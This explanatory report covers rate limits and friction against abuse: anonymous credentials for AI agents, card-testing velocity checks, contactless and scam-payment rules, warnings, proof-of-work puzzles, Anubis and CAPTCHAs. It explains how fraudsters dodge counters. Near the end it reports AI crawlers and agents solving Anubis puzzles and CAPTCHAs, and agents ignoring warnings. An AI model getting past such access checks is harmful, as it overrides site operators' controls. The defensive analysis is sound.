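4. The software sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the website that the issuer signed *s*, that *i* lies between 1 and 100, and that the tag follows from them, but reveals neither *s* nor *i*.
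5. The website checks the proof and looks for the tag in its list for that day. If the tag is already there, it refuses the request. Otherwise it adds the tag and allows the request.

Each credential has exactly 100 valid tags a day, so a 101st request must repeat one. To the website, the tags look like unrelated random values. *D* changes the next day, which gives the user 100 new tags. As with any counter, the website must check the list and add the tag in one atomic step.

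AI agents have revived interest in this technique. Agents often run in data centres, where thousands of people's agents may share a few internet addresses, so limits per address work badly. Logging in everywhere would solve that but would let websites track the agent's user. In 2025 Cloudflare proposed anonymous credentials as an alternative, and draft internet standards now describe two versions. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials follow roughly the steps above. Anonymous Credit Tokens hold a balance. The agent spends part of the balance and gets back a new token for the rest, which the website cannot connect to the old one. Credit tokens suit agents better when some requests use far more of a website's resources than others.

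The user's privacy limits what the website can do about abuse. The website cannot count how many different records one user has viewed, or add up small excesses over a month, because it cannot tell which requests belong together. If it catches a scraper on one request, it cannot use the tag to block the scraper's other 99 requests. Some designs let the website blacklist a misbehaving user without learning who they are, but they make each request slower to check.

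The issuer still has to prevent people from getting several credentials. Someone who obtains 50 can make 5,000 requests a day, and the website has no accounts to link. A user can also sell a credential or lend it to a friend. Some designs discourage this by tying the credential to a chip in the user's phone, so one more identity costs roughly as much as a cheap phone.

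## Limits on card and bank payments

In card fraud, the extra identities are usually other people's cards. A criminal with 10,000 stolen card numbers has 10,000 counting keys, each with an honest customer's history attached. Several companies handle every card payment, and each can count something different.

### What each company can count

Suppose a customer buys a $60 pair of shoes online. The shop sends the card details to a payment processor, which works with the shop's bank, known as the acquirer. The acquirer passes the request to a card network such as Visa, and the network forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and the answer returns by the same route within seconds.

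| Company | What it can count | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Cards, orders and failed payments per email address, device or internet address | The same card's use in other shops |
| Processor and acquirer | Payments and refusals across all the merchants they serve | Merchants that use their competitors |
| Network | Attempts on all its cards, at every merchant | Payments on other networks or by bank transfer |
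| Issuer | Everything the customer buys with the card, and how that compares with past habits | Attempts on other banks' cards from the same device |

A criminal can exploit each of these gaps. If someone tries 1,000 cards from many banks in one shop, each issuer may see only a handful of attempts, while the shop sees all 1,000. Someone who has a card number but not its three-digit security code can try all 1,000 possible codes, five in each of 200 shops. No shop then sees more than five attempts, but the issuer and the network can count up to 1,000 on that card.

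### Card testing

Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) distinguishes two forms of card testing. In an enumeration attack, the criminal varies the card number, expiry date, security code or postcode until a combination works. In account testing, the criminal makes one or two small payments to learn whether an account is active, then uses the card or sells its details.

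These attacks often concentrate on one range of card numbers that share their first digits because the same bank issued them. If a 16-digit number starts with eight fixed digits and ends with a check digit calculated from the rest, the other seven digits can vary, which gives 10 million possible numbers. A criminal needs to try each number only once or twice, so a limit per card doesn't stop the attack. A count per range can catch it. If a shop normally gets three refusals a day from one bank's cards and suddenly gets 400, that is good evidence of an attack, even though the shop has never seen any of the cards before.

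Visa recommends counting by several keys at once. Each has an obvious way around it.

| Counting key | Sign of card testing | How a criminal can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Repeated attempts with different details | Try each card once |
| Card-number range | A jump in approvals or refusals | Mix cards from many banks |
| Device or email address | Many cards used with the same one | Disguise the device and script new email addresses |
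| Internet address | Several failed payments | Use hijacked computers |
| Merchant | Refusals far above the daily average | Spread the attempts over many shops |

A criminal avoiding all five at once needs cards from many banks, many internet addresses and many poorly defended shops. That takes more resources than avoiding just one of the five, but nothing in the table suggests it is impossible.

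A spending cap hardly helps against card testing. Visa notes that test payments are often under $10, and merchants can ask an issuer to verify a card with a zero-dollar request. A thousand such requests add nothing to a spending total, so the merchant must count attempts, including the failed ones, which provide most of the evidence.

Criminals testing cards sometimes reverse a payment as soon as the issuer approves it, so even an approved test may barely affect the shop's sales figures. Visa therefore advises merchants to watch for a rise in reversals as well.

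Some of Visa's other advice would inconvenience honest customers. Visa suggests a CAPTCHA after, for example, five attempts from one internet address or card within a set time, which could affect students who share a university network. It also advises charities to set a minimum donation as high as most donors will accept, because criminals like websites where they can choose a tiny amount. Charities would presumably lose some of the smallest gifts.

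A merchant's velocity counters don't help when a criminal controls the merchant account. Visa describes criminals who open accounts for fake businesses, steal a real merchant's login, or set up cloned card terminals. In these cases, only the acquirer, the card network and the issuers can notice the pattern of transactions.

Visa's guide estimates the losses from enumeration at hundreds of millions of dollars but does not measure how much any of these checks prevents. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, estimates in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, a total of £1.68 billion. This figure is the industry's own and covers all defences together, so it does not show how much velocity checks contributed.

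Making each stolen card less useful may not reduce the total loss. According to the same report, British losses from remote purchases with stolen card details were £432.3 million in 2016 and £423.5 million in 2025. Over that time the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. UK Finance attributes the lower average to extra authentication, such as one-time passcodes sent to the customer's phone. Criminals seem to have compensated by using more cards.

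### Visa's thresholds for merchants

Visa also sets limits on the merchants and acquirers themselves. In a fact sheet on its Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa (2025) defines a monthly ratio for payments made without the physical card:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

A merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region is classed as "excessive" if it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month and they equal at least 1.5 percent of its payments. The percentage threshold was 2.2 percent until 1 April 2026, so a shop with 1,800 reports and disputes on 100,000 payments would not have been classed as excessive in March but would have been in April. The limits are stricter for an acquirer's whole portfolio, at 0.5 percent for the first level and 0.7 percent for the second, because one bad merchant has less effect on a large total.

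Dispute limits restrict how many of a merchant's payments are disputed, rather than how quickly it takes orders. A merchant can take 10,000 orders an hour without approaching the threshold, provided few of them lead to disputes. These limits respond late, because customers first have to notice a payment and complain about it. Disputes are also an imprecise sign of fraud, because a customer may dispute a payment over a parcel that never arrived.

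Visa acts on card testing only if a merchant receives at least 300,000 test attempts in a month and they make up at least 20 percent of its authorization requests. A lot of testing can therefore stay below these thresholds.

| Merchant | Genuine attempts a month | Test attempts a month | Share that are tests | Over both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | 5,000 | 100,000 | 95% | No |
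| Medium retailer | 700,000 | 300,000 | 30% | Yes |
| Large retailer | 4,000,000 | 800,000 | 17% | No |

Without the minimum number, 1,250 tests would put the small shop over 20 percent, and a criminal could run that many in an afternoon. The minimum protects small victims from penalties, but it also means that 800,000 tests spread over eight small shops would put none of them over the threshold. Visa could still detect the tests, because it monitors all its clients for account testing, and it can contact an acquirer about an attack of any size.

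Visa also decides which attempts count as tests. According to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, the ratio covers attacks that Visa's own detection system identifies. The threshold therefore depends on another pattern check, and attempts which that check misses do not count.

Another Checkout.com page, *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, lists fees of $4 or $8 for each dispute or fraud report, depending on the breach. At $8 each, 1,800 disputes or reports would cost $14,400 for the month. The fees give merchants and acquirers an incentive to install velocity checks that mostly protect other people, whereas home users had no such incentive to install the virus throttle.

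### Limits written into European law

European law limits the payments a payer can make without proving who they are. It generally requires "strong customer authentication", which means two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a card; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A contactless tap with a plastic card provides only the card, so it needs an exemption.

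*Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), a discussion paper from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the EU's limits on contactless payments. Each payment may be worth up to €50. The customer must also authenticate once the payments since the last check exceed either €150 in total or five in a row, depending on which limit the issuer has chosen.

A thief can spend at most €150 on a stolen card under the first limit and €250 under the second, and usually less, because the owner's contactless payments have used up part of the allowance. If the owner has spent €90 by contactless since last entering the PIN, the thief has €60 left under the first limit. The owner can restart the count at any time by entering the PIN, which the thief normally doesn't know.

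The issuer can keep this count on its own computers or on the card's chip. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) allows both, but tells firms to consider the risk of unauthorised payments and to monitor how well their method works. A counter on the chip is available even when a terminal is offline, while the issuer's counter is up to date only if terminals report payments promptly.

A different exemption in the EU's technical standards lets firms skip the check on some online card payments. The maximum amount is higher for firms with a lower fraud rate, which is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same kind.

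| Fraud rate no higher than | Largest exempt card payment | Rate × amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 | €0.13 |
| 0.06% | €250 | €0.15 |
| 0.01% | €500 | €0.05 |

The last column gives the expected fraud loss on a payment of the maximum size, assuming such payments are as risky as the firm's average payment. This loss stays about the same when the limit rises from €100 to €250, then falls by two thirds at €500. Larger payments are probably riskier than average, so the stricter standard at €500 seems reasonable.

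To use the exemption, a firm must keep its fraud rate low and also analyse each payment as it happens, looking for abnormal spending or an unusual location. The FCA explains that under the British version of the rule, a firm whose fraud rate rises above the reference rate must notify the regulator and stop using the exemption until the rate comes down again.

Unlike a fixed limit, this one tightens when a firm's fraud rate rises. A firm can qualify for a higher limit by detecting fraud better or by refusing more doubtful customers, including honest ones, and its fraud rate does not show which it has done.

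The EU has been replacing these authentication rules with a new payment services regulation. When the FCA published its discussion paper in March 2025, the EU had not decided what to do about its contactless limits.

### Britain drops its contactless limits

Britain inherited the EU rules and then raised the contactless amounts. The usual limit per tap rose from £30 to £45 in April 2020 and to £100 in October 2021. By then the cumulative limits were £300 in total or five taps in a row. The FCA removed all these figures from its rules on 19 March 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

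The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) replaces the legal caps on contactless payments with a single sentence. A firm may now skip authentication for any contactless payment that it identifies as "posing a low level of risk", as long as it monitors payments for fraud. The law used to cap losses whether or not a payment looked suspicious. It now relies on the firm's ability to identify low-risk payments, and the firm decides whether to keep a cap as well.

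The FCA made this decision partly to support economic growth and partly because prices had risen since 2021. Phone wallets such as Apple Pay already allow larger contactless payments, because the customer authenticates on the phone. The FCA's main reason was that banks must refund most customers whose cards thieves have used, so a bank that sets its limit too high pays for much of the resulting fraud itself. Contactless fraud was also low, at about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for unauthorised card fraud as a whole.

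In the final consultation, 84 percent of the 155 public responses opposed the change, mostly because people expected it to lead to higher limits and more fraud. People who respond to consultations are not a random sample, but a representative survey for UK Finance also found that 76 percent wanted a limit of £100 or less. Many respondents asked to set their own limits. Most big high street banks already offer this, but the industry estimates that fewer than 1 percent of customers who can change their limit do so.

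Banks were not keen on higher limits either. UK Finance told the FCA that raising the £100 limit would bring little economic benefit and might encourage card theft. This fits the spending data in the FCA's *Quarterly Consultation* (2025), which show that 82 percent of contactless payments are below £25 and over 90 percent are below £50. A higher limit per tap would therefore save a PIN entry on only a small share of purchases. Banks did, however, want more freedom over the running limits.

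The earlier increases give some idea of the risk. UK Finance's figures cover the years before and after both of them.

| Year | Limit per tap | Card fraud in UK shops | Lost and stolen card fraud | All card fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £30 | £64.3m | £94.8m | 8.4p |
| 2020 | £30, then £45 | £48.9m | £78.9m | 7.6p |
| 2021 | £45, then £100 | £48.3m | £77.2m | 6.3p |
| 2022 | £100 | £72.0m | £100.2m | 6.0p |
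| 2023 | £100 | £88.7m | £104.0m | 5.8p |
| 2024 | £100 | £85.3m | £111.7m | 6.0p |
| 2025 | £100 | £86.3m | £109.8m | 5.7p |

Card fraud in shops rose by almost half in the first full year of the £100 limit and was 38 percent above its 2019 level by 2023. The higher limit may not explain the rise, because the pandemic had closed many shops in 2020 and 2021, which would have reduced fraud in them whatever the limit was. The figures for shops also include purchases made with a stolen PIN. The last column is no better as a test of the limit, because it is mostly online fraud.

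Contactless fraud came to £41.5 million in 2023, 19 percent more than in 2022, and reached £46.8 million in 2025. It grew by about a third in three years while the limit stayed at £100. More contactless spending could explain much of this growth. Since fraud can rise without a change in the limit, it is hard to attribute any rise to the limit.

In the FCA's worst case, every firm raises its limits to £150 per tap and £450 in total, criminals react as they did to the 2021 increase, and fraud rises by up to £31.3 million a year. The FCA calls this a 131 percent increase, which implies a starting point of about £24 million. UK Finance's total for 2024 works out at about £43 million, so the FCA may have counted fraud on plastic cards but not phones. The FCA considers the worst case highly unlikely, since firms would pay for the fraud and most planned no change.

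A contactless limit can remain in shops after it is removed from the law. Many card terminals reject contactless card payments above £100 until they are reprogrammed, and the industry's own rules would also have to change. Canada has no legal limit, but its payments industry had set one of C$250. The FCA still recommends limits as a clear way to identify low-risk payments, and notes that they are "easily understood by customers".

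The latest annual fraud figures end in December 2025, before the change took effect. If banks keep their old limits, as most were expected to, the 2026 figures will be weak evidence of the new rule's effect. Comparing banks that raise their limits with banks that don't will be a better test.

### When the real customer makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, the criminal persuades the real customer to send the money. British customers lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. Losses from unauthorised fraud, such as the use of somebody else's card, fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million.

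A pattern check built to catch thieves looks for signs that someone other than the customer is making the payment. A thief may use a new device in an unfamiliar place, and tends to spend fast because the owner may soon cancel the card. In a scam, the customer makes the payment from their own phone at home, enters the right password and passes every further check. Often only the recipient is new, which is also common in legitimate payments.

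UK Finance describes criminals who trick customers into revealing a one-time passcode, then use it to add the stolen card to a phone wallet. The customer gives away the code but does not authorise the purchases that follow. The thief avoids the contactless limit because wallet payments do not have one.

The pace of scam payments varies a good deal, as averages calculated from UK Finance's figures for 2025 show.

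| Type of scam | Cases | Payments per case | Average payment | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase: goods that never arrive | 175,809 | 1.5 | £450 | £670 |
| Romance: a false relationship | 6,335 | 9.7 | £640 | £6,200 |
| Investment: a false or worthless investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | £3,900 | £14,900 |

A typical purchase scam involves one or two payments of a few hundred pounds. No sensible velocity check would stop these, because they look like payments for a used bicycle. Romance scams involve more payments, but ten payments of £640 over several months could look like rent or help to a relative.

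Investment scams often start with small payments, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. The customer unknowingly builds up a history of growing payments, and a system that compares each payment with earlier ones may come to treat the large ones as normal.

A daily spending cap still limits losses when the customer is deceived, but only per day, and scams can run for a long time. The owner of a stolen card may notice within hours, whereas UK Finance says that victims of romance and investment scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened. Under a cap of £500 a day, a customer deceived for 30 days could still lose £15,000, slightly more than the average loss to an investment scam. A much lower cap would also block large legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a flat.

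Counting the payments an account receives may work better than counting those it sends. If 100 people each send one payment to a newly opened account, each sender's bank may see only one ordinary transfer, but the recipient's bank can count 100 different senders. A new charity or a popular market trader could produce the same pattern, so a high count is a reason to check the account, not proof of fraud. Criminals can also split the money among mules, people who let others move money through their accounts. UK Finance's members reported disrupting 12,438 mules in 2025.

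British banks can also compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, which helps when a criminal poses as the customer's solicitor or bank. The share of all losses from such scams fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. The check is little use when the customer intends to pay the criminal, as in purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams. Losses from these scams rose by 35 percent in 2025 to £437 million.

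UK Finance argues that technology and telephone companies should share the cost of scams, because most scams start on their services. UK Finance represents the banks that have to reimburse victims, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its figures suggest that banks see many scams too late. By the time the customer opens the banking app, the criminal may have spent weeks winning the customer's trust. The bank can still question the customer or hold the payment for a cooling-off period, but it can rarely tell from a count of payments when to do so.

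Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most individual victims who pay scammers by domestic transfer, up to £85,000. Victims must claim within 13 months of the payment, so someone who discovers a romance scam after two years may be too late to recover the earliest payments.

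## Delays, warnings and computational cost as friction

Instead of refusing a payment it suspects is a scam, a bank can hold the money for a day or show the customer a warning first. Friction like this can give somebody time to notice a problem and reverse it, make a person reconsider, or make it harder to do something many times.

Delays, warnings and computing requirements affect different actors. A delay slows both people and programs, as the virus throttle's queue slowed worms, but it prevents harm only if somebody uses the time. A warning works only on someone who reads it and is willing to change their mind. Requiring a second of computing per action barely affects someone who acts once but heavily burdens someone who acts a million times, whether by hand or with a program. It does little to deter people with cheap computing power or access to other people's computers.

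### Holding a payment

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective factual basis for the suspicion. An unusual payment can justify an inquiry but doesn't necessarily justify a delay, so a bank usually needs more evidence than a velocity check provides before it can hold the money.

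The bank is supposed to spend the delay contacting the customer or others, such as the police, and to hold the payment no longer than that takes. It may also try to talk the customer out of paying. Some firms told the FCA that persuasion matters because a customer who trusts the criminal may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. If the payment turns out to be genuine, the bank must cover interest and charges that the delay caused, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not the profit on a missed investment. The FCA notes that banks have no duty to delay a payment in this way.

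Singapore uses a numerical threshold instead of suspicion to decide which bank transfers to stop. According to OCBC's web page *Shared Responsibility Framework*, the rule applies when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves an account within 24 hours. Since 15 October 2025, the major banks have either rejected such transfers or held them for 24 hours, and customers cannot opt out. Fintech News Singapore reports that a customer can cancel a held transfer, or verify an urgent one at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone. If the customer does nothing, the bank releases the money after 24 hours.

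A rule this simple is easy to work around. Suppose a criminal controls an account with S$100,000, and the bank measures each day's transfers against that day's opening balance. The criminal can take S$50,000 on the first day, because exactly half is not over the limit, and S$25,000 on the second. The remaining S$25,000 is below the minimum balance, so the rule no longer protects it. Emptying the account takes a little over 48 hours. The delay still helps the owner, who has a much better chance of noticing the theft in two days than in ten minutes.

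In the Scam-Safe Accord of November 2023, Australian banks promised warnings and "risk-based delays". The Australian Banking Association says these apply when a customer adds or changes a payee or raises a payment limit. The industry's summaries do not specify a standard length for the delays. Seniors Discount Club's *Banks delay instant money transactions to prevent rising scams*, a weak source for a banking rule, reports the association's head as saying that some banks were considering 24 or 48 hours for large payments to new recipients.

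In *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) proposed a one-hour delay for transfers of ₹10,000 or more, with exemptions for payments to merchants and recurring payments. Transfers above that amount made up about 45 percent of reported fraud cases but 98.5 percent of the money lost, so the threshold would have spared many small payments with little loss of protection. Customers could have cancelled a transfer during the hour, or skipped the wait by approving the payment or recipient in advance. The RBI conceded that criminals might persuade victims to give this approval.

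| Country | Trigger | Length | Who can end or override the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, from October 2024 | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer | Up to four business days | The bank |
| Singapore, from October 2025 | Over half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves in 24 hours | 24 hours, or rejection | The customer can cancel, or verify an urgent payment with the bank |
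| Australia, announced November 2023 | Risk-based, mainly for new or changed payees and raised limits | No common length announced | No common rule announced |
| India, proposed April 2026 | A transfer of ₹10,000 or more, with exemptions | One hour | The customer can cancel, or exempt a payment or recipient |

The Indian delay never took effect. The central bank's draft rules of November 2026 leave it out, as Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports. The draft would give customers a "stop switch" that blocks their outgoing payments, and let them set their own limits, which would override any higher limit the bank allows. *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud*, by Mithun MK, gives July 2027 as the proposed start for most of the rules.

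### Did the holds reduce fraud?

The most detailed official results come from Britain, and they appear to conflict. The consultancy Frontier Economics evaluated Britain's scam policies for the Payment Systems Regulator. Its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the main instant-payment system, was about 21 percent (£73 million) lower in the year after October 2024 than in 2023. But UK Finance's figures show that scam losses rose by 19 percent in 2025.

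The Frontier Economics and UK Finance figures conflict mostly because the two organisations date scams differently. Frontier Economics uses the day the customer paid, while UK Finance uses the day the bank closed the claim. UK Finance's total for 2025 therefore includes older investment scams that victims were slow to recognise. Frontier's total leaves out recent scams that nobody had reported when it collected the data in December 2025, so the true fall may be smaller than 21 percent.

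Neither figure measures the effect of holds. Frontier Economics evaluated the rule that makes banks reimburse victims, together with the publication of data on each bank's record. Reimbursement became compulsory on 7 October 2024, only 23 days before the longer holds became legal, and both changes applied to all firms at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest previous fraud rates, which had the most to gain from better controls. Frontier takes this as evidence that reimbursement was a key cause. A bank that has to refund its customers has a stronger reason to hold suspicious payments, so the two changes may have worked together.

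Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the reimbursement rule does not cover. International scam payments increased, and Frontier Economics estimates that if the rule caused most of that increase, it added £39 million a year in losses, over half of the £73 million saved.

The effect of Australia's delays is just as hard to separate from the effects of the other measures in the package. *Chapter 5* of a Parliament of Australia report covering scams lists the delays alongside a system for checking recipients' names, biometric checks on new accounts, shared intelligence and limits on risky payment channels. In a statement, the Australian Banking Association celebrates the first fall in scam losses in six years, but links it to cooperation between industries, not to delays.

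Singapore's hold also came on top of older defences. The country's central bank (MAS) and the Association of Banks in Singapore (2022) had already announced a default online transfer limit of S$5,000 or lower and a kill switch for customers' accounts. There appears to be no official estimate of what the 2025 hold added to these. The burden on honest customers is more visible. Fintech News Singapore reports that people wrote to a newspaper to complain about delays to genuine payments, including transfers to a customer's own account at another bank. In a statement from the Association of Banks in Singapore (2025), an MAS official accepted that larger payments might face delays and promised to keep working on the problem.

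A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading in India. Reported digital payment fraud there rose from about ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to ₹228 billion in 2024, then barely changed in 2025, at ₹229 billion. If the one-hour wait had begun in January 2025, it would have appeared to stop the increase, even though fraud levelled off without it.

### Who uses the time

A scam hold often leaves the decision to cancel with the person the criminal has deceived. In Singapore, the payment goes through unless the customer objects, and a customer who still believes the criminal's story has no reason to object. A day's wait helps if the scam depends on panic, but it does less against a romance scam that has already lasted for months.

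India's draft rules would address this by letting customers name another adult who must approve transfers above an amount they choose, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). If that person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer, whereas in Singapore the payment goes through if nobody responds. The RBI argued that a trusted person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the victim, though it also worried about delays when that person is unavailable. The 'trusted person' option would be voluntary and wouldn't cover UPI, the country's popular instant-payment system, which limits how much fraud it could stop.

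British bank staff already do something similar under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, which lets them call the police when they suspect a scam, while the customer is still in the branch. UK Finance counts 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and £58.8 million saved, or about £4,900 a call. In one case, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to withdraw money because the company had demanded another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. The customers might well have paid despite an on-screen warning, because they had already paid once.

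### Warnings and forwarding limits

A warning is easy to show, but people may not read it. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent participants in a laboratory study simulated phishing emails that linked to copies of real shopping sites. Ninety-seven percent fell for at least one. When the browser blocked the page and required a choice, 79 percent heeded the warning, but only one participant heeded a notice that didn't interrupt them.

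Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) measured how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in everyday use of the browsers Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates. Those warnings are often false alarms, which may be one reason people had learned to click through them. A bank that warns about every new recipient risks teaching its customers to click through its warnings too.

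These studies probably overstate how well a warning would work against a payment scam. People usually read a fake email alone, whereas a scammer on the phone can describe the bank's warning to the victim in advance and supply answers to its questions.

WhatsApp's forwarding limits add friction without telling users that anything is wrong. In January 2019, after a trial in India, the company cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five. It said that forwarding fell by 25 percent. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards, and reported a 70 percent fall in such messages. Both figures count forwards regardless of content, so they don't show how much of the lost traffic was false or harmful.

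A message can still reach a large audience under a lower forwarding limit. Suppose everyone who receives a message forwards it to as many people as the app allows, and nobody receives it twice. With a limit of 20 recipients, the message reaches 3.2 million people in the fifth round. With a limit of five, it reaches about 2 million in the ninth. The lower limit roughly doubles the time, but the audience still grows in every round.

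Melo, Vieira and colleagues also found, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), that the limits delayed the spread of content considerably but did not stop highly viral content. They ran simulations using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The study came out before the one-chat rule, which is stricter because a single forward to one person no longer multiplies the audience. But users can still repeat the forward by hand or send the message to a large group.

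Delaying a rumour is useful if a fact-checker, an election official or the police can respond in the extra time. If nobody does, the rumour still reaches most of the same people eventually.

### Making a computer pay

A system can also require senders to spend computing time. Dwork and Naor proposed this in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). Before sending an email, the sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard problem whose answer is easy to check. One of their examples was finding a square root modulo a large prime number, which takes many multiplications, while checking the answer takes only one.

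Later systems, beginning with Adam Back's Hashcash in 1997, use a hash function instead, which scrambles text into 0s and 1s just as HyperBitT scrambles phone numbers. For email, such a puzzle can work as follows:

1. The sender's program combines the recipient's address, the date and the message into one text.
2. It adds a trial number and computes the hash of the whole text.
3. If the hash begins with at least *k* zeros, the program has found a solution. Otherwise it changes the trial number and tries again.
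4. It sends the message with the successful number.
5. The recipient's program computes one hash and checks that it begins with *k* zeros.

Each digit has an even chance of being 0, so a solution takes 2^*k* attempts on average. With *k* = 20, that is about a million. A computer that tries a million hashes a second needs about one second per message, which a person sending ten emails wouldn't notice. A spammer with a million messages would need more than 11 days on the same machine. Including the recipient's address stops the spammer from reusing one solution for everybody, and including the date limits how far ahead the spammer can prepare.

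Unlike a per-account rate limit, a computational puzzle can be imposed without knowing who the sender is. A sender who creates a thousand new email addresses still needs just as much computation to solve each puzzle.

### A price that honest senders cannot afford

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton took two approaches to working out how hard the puzzle would have to be. The first was to find the price at which sending spam stops being profitable. The second assumed that spammers solve the puzzles on hijacked computers they don't pay for, so only the number of machines and the hours in a day limit how much spam they can send.

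With round figures in place of theirs, the second calculation goes like this. Suppose spammers send 30 billion messages a day and control a million hijacked machines. If each puzzle takes *t* seconds, they can send at most

1,000,000 × 86,400 / *t*

messages a day. To reduce spam by 99 percent, to 300 million messages, *t* has to be 288 seconds, or nearly five minutes. Every computer can then send only 300 messages a day, including the honest ones. A school that wants to write to 1,000 parents would have to keep one computer busy for 80 hours.

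Laurie and Clayton used two methods to estimate how difficult the puzzles would need to be to deter spammers, and both gave similar results. They then compared those difficulty levels with records from a large internet provider and found that significant numbers of honest senders could not have kept up their normal activity. The puzzles impose work on each machine, but a spammer's million machines are hijacked, so the burden falls on their owners.

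Exemptions or easier puzzles for some senders would help, but both depend on telling good senders from bad ones, which the puzzle was supposed to make unnecessary. Dwork and Naor had already suggested that people could accept mail from regular correspondents without a puzzle, and that an authority could hold a secret shortcut for approved bulk mail. Liu and Camp argued in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006) for giving easier puzzles to senders with a good reputation.

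### Anubis

Hash puzzles returned in 2025 as a defence against scrapers collecting data for AI systems. Xe Iaso, a programmer whose server had been struggling with an Amazon crawler, released a free program called Anubis, which stands in front of a website and gives each new browser a puzzle. At the common setting, the hash must begin with four hexadecimal zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so this takes 16^4 = 65,536 attempts on average. A browser that succeeds receives a cookie that exempts it from further puzzles, by default for a week.

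The wait is short on an ordinary computer, though an old phone may take noticeably longer. A scraper using a processor that computes 2 million hashes a second needs about 0.03 seconds per puzzle. If renting the processor costs 5 cents an hour, a million puzzles cost about 45 cents. A scraper that keeps its cookies pays even less per page, because one solution covers a week of visits to that site.

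The security researcher Tavis Ormandy made this objection in *Why are anime catgirls blocking my access to the Linux kernel?* (2025), whose title refers to the Anubis mascot. Ormandy counted 11,508 websites using Anubis and estimated that a single modest processor could solve one puzzle for each in about six minutes. The puzzles hinder honest visitors with slow devices, or with JavaScript (the language that runs programs in a browser) switched off, more than they hinder a company with a data centre.

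When the free-software project GNOME installed Anubis in early 2025, an administrator reported that only 3 percent of about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours passed the puzzle. Some of the failed requests may have come from people who gave up or had JavaScript switched off. A price of a few hundred-thousandths of a cent is too low to explain why so many scrapers stopped. More likely, they were simple programs that could not run the puzzle's code, or that threw away their cookies and met a new puzzle at every page.

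Anubis may have worked mainly as a test of whether the visitor had a full browser, which would stop working once scrapers improved. In August 2025 the code-hosting service Codeberg, which used Anubis, reported that AI crawlers could now solve its puzzles. Operators can make the puzzle harder, but each extra hexadecimal zero multiplies the work by 16 for every visitor. Two more zeros would raise a scraper's bill for a million puzzles to about $115, but a phone that used to solve one puzzle in a second would need more than four minutes.

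### CAPTCHAs and AI systems

A CAPTCHA requires human attention instead of computing time. This should hinder programs most, since they have no human attention to give, but only if they cannot solve the puzzle.

AI systems were already solving many of these puzzles in 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which tested 20 types of interactive puzzle, found that people solved 93.3 percent and the best AI agent 40 percent. That year, the company Roundtable also tested three AI models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to pick out pictures of things like buses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5 28 percent. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures are better read as a minimum for current systems.

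Even the weaker results would be enough for most abuse. A program that passes 40 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. Limiting attempts would help, but it would also lock out some people, because humans fail one puzzle in 15 in the *Open CaptchaWorld* figures.

An abuser can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) found services that charged as little as $1 per thousand, or a tenth of a cent each. That price may deter somebody who wants to post a million worthless comments, but it won't deter a ticket broker who expects to make $50 on each ticket.

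### A pause that a program can wait out

Friction relies on people getting bored, frightened or suspicious. A customer may hang up on a scammer during a one-hour wait, and a WhatsApp user may decide that a rumour isn't worth forwarding five more times. A program, however, will just wait out a delay. An AI agent can read a warning, but it may not stop.

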